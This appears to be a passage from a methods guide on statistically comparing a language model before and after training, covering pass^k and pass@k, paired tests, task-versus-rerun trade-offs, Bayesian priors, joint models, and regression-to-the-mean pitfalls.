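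1. Write down two claims before running anything. The floor claim could be that pass^8 rises on tasks the old version can already solve, and the peak claim that pass@64 rises over all tasks. The intended use determines each *k*: how many successes in a row a user needs, or how many attempts someone will check. Fix the statistical tests and the smallest gain that would matter at the same time.
2. Sort candidate tasks with a first batch of runs by the old version. Keep many that it nearly always solves, many that it never solves and some in between. Leave out tasks that are easy to guess or that appear in the training data. Don't use this batch again.
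3. Check the answer keys before seeing which version a correction would favor.
4. Give both versions the same tools, settings and token limit, with a limit high enough for almost every answer to finish. Then test whether the remaining cut-off answers matter. In its 32,000-token test, Yang found that DeepScaleR's crossover would survive even if up to 83% of the base model's cut-off failures had been successes.
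5. Run each version at least as many times as the largest *k*, alternating between them over the same period. Add another batch of runs by the old version and analyze it as if it were a trained model, to see how much change appears without training.
6. Reword a random sample of the tasks in several ways. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the worst wording is almost impossible to predict without running the model in question, so a list of wordings that troubled other models is a poor substitute.
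7. Calculate the change in pass^k and pass@k on each task, then average over tasks. Testing each claim at the 2.5% level keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

The new version resembles F if only pass^8 clearly rises, and C if only pass@64 does. If a result is unclear, the evaluator should check whether the confidence interval excludes the smallest gain that would matter, because performance may still have changed.

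Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on 507 tasks from five business settings, such as booking and banking support. Success in a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the setting. The overall changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically clear, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. They conclude that training mainly made solvable tasks more dependable. That is the most likely explanation, but gains on very hard tasks could still appear with more than 20 attempts.

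### Comparing the versions on each task

Tasks usually differ in difficulty far more than two versions of a model differ in ability. If an evaluator compares the two versions' averages as though they came from separate tests, the variation in difficulty counts as noise. A paired analysis removes this variation by subtracting the two versions' scores on each task before averaging. In the shared example, with 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the standard error of F's 12-point gain is 5.2 points without pairing and 1.7 with it.

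Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed a paired test for a related problem. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and they need to know whether it got worse. The test is a one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947. It ignores tasks on which both versions pass or both fail. Suppose *g* tasks changed from fail to pass and *l* changed from pass to fail. If the versions are equally accurate, each change is equally likely to go either way, so the chance of at least *g* gains is

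Σⱼ choose(*g* + *l*, *j*) / 2^(*g* + *l*), with *j* running from *g* to *g* + *l*

To look for a loss, the evaluator swaps *g* and *l*. With one run per version, F would typically gain 18 tasks and lose 6, which gives a probability of 1.1%. An unpaired test of 56 against 68 passes gives 3.9%. C would gain about 26 tasks and lose about 14, which gives a probability of 4.0%. The paired test therefore detects both improvements but doesn't show what kind each one is.

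Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Storing some of the model's intermediate results in 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, while treating the two scores as independent would give about 0.44. They also tried four changes that should have no effect in theory, such as rerunning the same command or using a different chip. Results differed on 1.3–2.8% of questions, and their statistical test correctly found no loss of accuracy.

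Kübler and colleagues say that their method can detect a drop of only 0.3 points, but their evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. They run three tests and count a degradation if any p-value is below 5%. For the 0.3-point drop, which was in a 70B model, one test gave a p-value of 2.5%. Correcting for three tests raises that to 7.5%, above their threshold.

They also recommend removing questions that rarely flip, to save computing time when only average accuracy matters. In a study of floors and peaks, this would remove the most useful tasks. On a large knowledge test, they ran the original model ten times and dropped the questions whose result never changed, nearly half the total. With 8-bit storage, 1,864 questions flipped, including 202 of the dropped ones. Flips on dropped questions include new failures on questions the model had always passed and new successes on questions it had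 always failed.

With several runs per task, the evaluator can use the difference in each task's success rate instead of a single pass or fail. A permutation test then swaps the "before" and "after" labels at random on each task, keeping the task's runs together, and measures how often the resulting gain is at least as large as the observed one.

### More tasks or more runs

Counting reruns as new tasks understates the uncertainty. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, a model attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. The correct standard error of its average success rate was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, and that figure kept shrinking with more reruns of the same 20 tasks.

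Yang splits the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison into two parts. With *N* tasks and *n* runs of each task by each version,

variance of the average change = (1/*N*) × [variance of the true change across tasks + average run-to-run noise per task]

More runs reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both. For accuracy, the noise per task is [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/*n*, where *p* and *q* are the success probabilities before and after training. The table gives the standard error of the 12-point gain if the tasks are a random sample with the shared example's mix of difficulties.

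| Tasks × runs per version | Total runs per version | Standard error for F | Standard error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |

C's gain comes entirely from a fifth of the tasks, so its size depends on how many of those tasks happen to be in the sample. With 100 tasks, reruns cannot reduce C's standard error below 2.4 points. F's gain is spread more evenly, so reruns remain useful for longer.

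The losses in Yang's study were concentrated in even fewer tasks. Yang calculated the power, or chance of detecting a real loss, of several designs for DeepScaleR with a 16,000-token limit and a 1% false-alarm rate. With about a million generated answers, 4,000 tasks with 128 runs per version gave a power of 0.88, but 1,000 tasks with 512 runs gave only 0.49. ProRL's estimated loss was smaller, and a power of 0.80 at a 5% false-alarm rate required 8,000 tasks with 256 runs per version, or 4.1 million answers.

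Repeated runs are still useful. Across many pairs of models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger of the two parts in paired comparisons of accuracy. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2–4 points with both pairing and averaging over many runs.

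Wang and Yang agree once we account for cost. If an extra task costs no more than an extra run, adding tasks is always better than adding reruns for measuring accuracy, because the noise depends only on the total number of runs. But someone has to write each new task and check its answer key. When tasks are scarce, reruns are worth adding until the noise falls well below the variation in true gains. The noise equals that variation at about 39 runs for F and 6 for C.

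The choice of *k* also sets a minimum number of runs per task, and adding more tasks can't make up for having fewer runs. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that success counts from *n* runs per task generally can't determine pass@k exactly when *k* is greater than *n*, even with unlimited tasks. They used four public sets of results with 10,000 runs per problem to test how precisely 16 runs per problem could determine the failure rate at 1,000 attempts. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the set.

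Readers also can't interpret a standard error without knowing which tasks it refers to. Milletarì and Kundu report a gain of 9.3 points on 104 booking tasks, with a standard error of 1.1. With 20 runs per task, run-to-run noise alone would produce about that much error, so the standard error seems to apply only to the gain on those 104 tasks. Scores on 35 of the tasks changed by more than chance would easily explain, some up and some down, so the gain on a new set of booking tasks is less certain.

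### A posterior for each success rate

With few runs, the observed success rate of a single task can be misleading. If a model fails a task eight times out of eight, the estimate is 0 and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, although *p* could easily be 0.1. A Bayesian analysis instead starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of *p*, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, *c* successes in *n* runs give a posterior with

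mean = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(*n* + 3)

After eight failures, the posterior mean is 0.1, and there is a 95% probability that *p* is below 0.28.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking models by the average of these posterior means. In tests with eleven models, this ranking settled after about 27 runs per problem on one mathematics contest, compared with 49 for pass@k. On another, it took 44 runs, while pass@k took 70.

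That comparison favors the Bayesian method, because the reference was a ranking by average accuracy over 80 runs. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian ranking is always the same as the ranking by average accuracy, so the method was compared with its own ranking after 80 runs. Pass@k measures something else and may correctly rank the models differently. With few runs, the Bayesian method's advantage is a sensible measure of uncertainty, not a better way to find peak capability.

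The uniform prior can make estimates of peak capability worse. After eight failures in eight runs, it implies a pass@8 of 0.47, but the true value for the base model's 20 hard tasks is 0. The direct formula also gives 0, so it remains the better choice for any *k* up to *n*.

A prior estimated from all the tasks together is usually more accurate than a uniform one. If the success rates roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate for one task becomes

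*p* ≈ (*c* + α)/(*n* + α + β)

This pulls extreme results toward the average, especially when *n* is small. For the base model in the shared example, a well-estimated prior reduces the typical error for one task from 26 points to 21 with two runs, but only from 8.2 to 8.0 with twenty. In *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), this formula also gave better reward estimates during training than the raw success rate did.

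The beta distribution is still an assumption. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to forecast pass@k for any *k* by averaging 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over such a distribution. Singh and Singh show that such forecasts can be badly wrong when *k* exceeds the number of runs. On one set of mathematics problems, a beta forecast understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85, under one reasonable way of estimating the true rates.

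Each version also needs its own prior. Hariri and colleagues suggest using a base model's results as the prior for its fine-tuned version. This could help to rank several models with few runs, but in a before-and-after study it would hide the effect of training. If the evaluator uses 20 runs of the old version as the prior for 20 runs of the new one, the estimated gain is roughly half the true gain.

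### One model for all the data

The evaluator can also fit a single statistical model that separates several causes of a change. Let *v* stand for the version (before or after training), *i* for the task and *r* for the wording. If a version passes *c* of *n* runs, then

*cᵥᵢᵣ* ~ Binomial(*n*, *Pᵥᵢᵣ*)

*Pᵥᵢᵣ* = *dᵥ* × σ(θᵥ − *bᵢ* + γᵥᵢ + δᵥᵢᵣ)

Here θ is the version's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and 1 − *d* is the version's lapse rate. γ is the model-by-task interaction, and δ is the effect of a particular wording on that version. Both are normally distributed around zero. The formula extends one from Stanford AIMS Lab that contains θ, *b* and γ. It assumes that the tasks can't be solved by guessing.

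Each part of the data determines a different term, and some causes remain confounded, meaning that the data can't separate them.

| Data | What they determine | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' results on the tasks | Difficulty *b* | Difficulty for other models and for this one, if the two differ |
| Many runs of very easy tasks | Lapse rate 1 − *d* | Lapses and a slight weakness on every easy task |
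| Tasks that a version solves about half the time | Ability θ | Ability and an interaction that all these tasks share |
| Repeated runs of each task | Stable effects, as opposed to chance | A weakness and a wrong key; a new skill and a memorized answer |
| Repeated runs of several wordings | γ and δ separately | A weakness on the task and bad luck in the choice of wordings |
| Tasks with no successes | An upper bound on *P* | Impossible tasks and very rare successes |

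The division between ability and interaction is partly a convention. Adding 1 to a version's θ and subtracting 1 from all its γ values changes no prediction, so the evaluator has to require that the interactions average zero. If that average includes the 20 hard tasks, some of C's gain counts as ability. Averaging over only the easy and medium tasks describes C better, since it leaves C's ability unchanged and assigns the whole gain to interactions on the hard tasks.

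The interactions must also be allowed to differ between the versions. Yang tried a simpler model in which the success rate before training fully determines the rate afterwards. For ProRL with the 32,000-token limit, it predicted a crossover at *k* = 11, but the measured curves crossed at *k* = 25. Duan's finding that different tasks improve in different base models also supports a separate term for each model and task. For one base model, a problem's gain had almost no correlation (0.04) with its similarity to public training problems, so memorization probably does not explain most of those gains.

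The analyst has to make a similar choice about rewordings of a question. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meanings and assumes one success rate for each group. This prevents ten versions of a question from counting as ten tasks, but it also assumes that wording has no effect on the success rate. The δ term keeps the grouping but allows a model to have a lower success rate on one wording than on the others.

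To check whether γ is worth including, the evaluator can fit the statistical model to some runs and predict the others. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, independent interactions can be tested only on new runs of the same tasks, because they give no information about unseen tasks. An interaction with structure, such as the map that Luo and colleagues used, can also be used to predict results on tasks a language model hasn't attempted.

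Even if the joint model fits well, its results depend on the assumed curve shape and normal distributions, so the directly measured changes in pass^k and pass@k should remain the main result. The joint model is more useful for explaining those changes.

### Selecting the worst tasks

An evaluator may want to know whether training improved performance on the tasks where the old version did worst. Retesting on those tasks after training will usually show an improvement, even if training had no effect.

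If an evaluator runs each of the base model's 40 medium tasks four times, and each task has a *p* of 0.5, about 12 or 13 tasks will by chance have no more than one success, with an average success rate of 20%. If the evaluator selects these tasks and runs the unchanged model on them again, the model will pass about 50% of the time, an apparent gain of 30 points. Even if training had lowered *p* to 0.4, the selected tasks would seem to improve from 20% to 40%. With the unchanged model, tasks that had three or four successes would seem to drop from 80% to 50%.

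This is regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average. It warns that the effect can look like a benefit of treatment when a study has no comparison group.

To fix this, the evaluator splits the old version's runs, using the first four to select tasks and the other four to measure the starting point. In the example, the second set gives about 50%, so the false gain disappears. The evaluator can also swap the two sets and average the results to use all eight runs.

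*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) applied this remedy to a benchmark that tests agents with and without a "skill", a package of instructions for a kind of task. Among combinations that had succeeded in at least 80% of the selection runs without the skill, adding it seemed to lower success by 16.1 points, but the loss was only 0.5 points on runs held back from the selection. Among combinations selected because the skill seemed to hurt, the loss shrank from 56.2 points on the selection runs to 9.9 on the held-back runs. The remaining loss was statistically clear, so it was probably real.

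Regression to the mean can occur even when a model gives identical answers every time. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model trained on programs it had proposed itself. The first round of training seemed to help on the original exam, whose questions had been chosen using the base model's answers. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, the base model scored 8.3% and the trained model 8.7%, a difference well within chance. The trained model missed 37% of the questions the base model had answered correctly, and correctly answered 3.8% of those the base model had missed. Rerunning the base model reproduced its results exactly, so reruns alone could not have revealed the problem. Later rounds of training brought a real gain, to 16.7%.

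Choosing tasks that the old version "never" solved also selects for results that were bad by chance. *Phantom Gains* (2026) lists 29 rarely solved problems, 13 of which had no successes in one set of baseline runs but one to three in another. It recommends pooling baseline runs before calling a problem unsolved. An evaluator can do this and still hold back one set of baseline runs to measure the change.

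The same error arises when a developer tests several trained versions and reports the best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − *h*²) × *s* × κ

where *s* is the standard deviation of the measured gains, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. There is a further term for errors that all the versions share, which is zero on a fresh set of tasks. With ten equally good versions and a standard error of 2 points, *h*² is 0 and κ is 1.54, so the best one appears about 3 points better than it is. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and measuring its gain on another.
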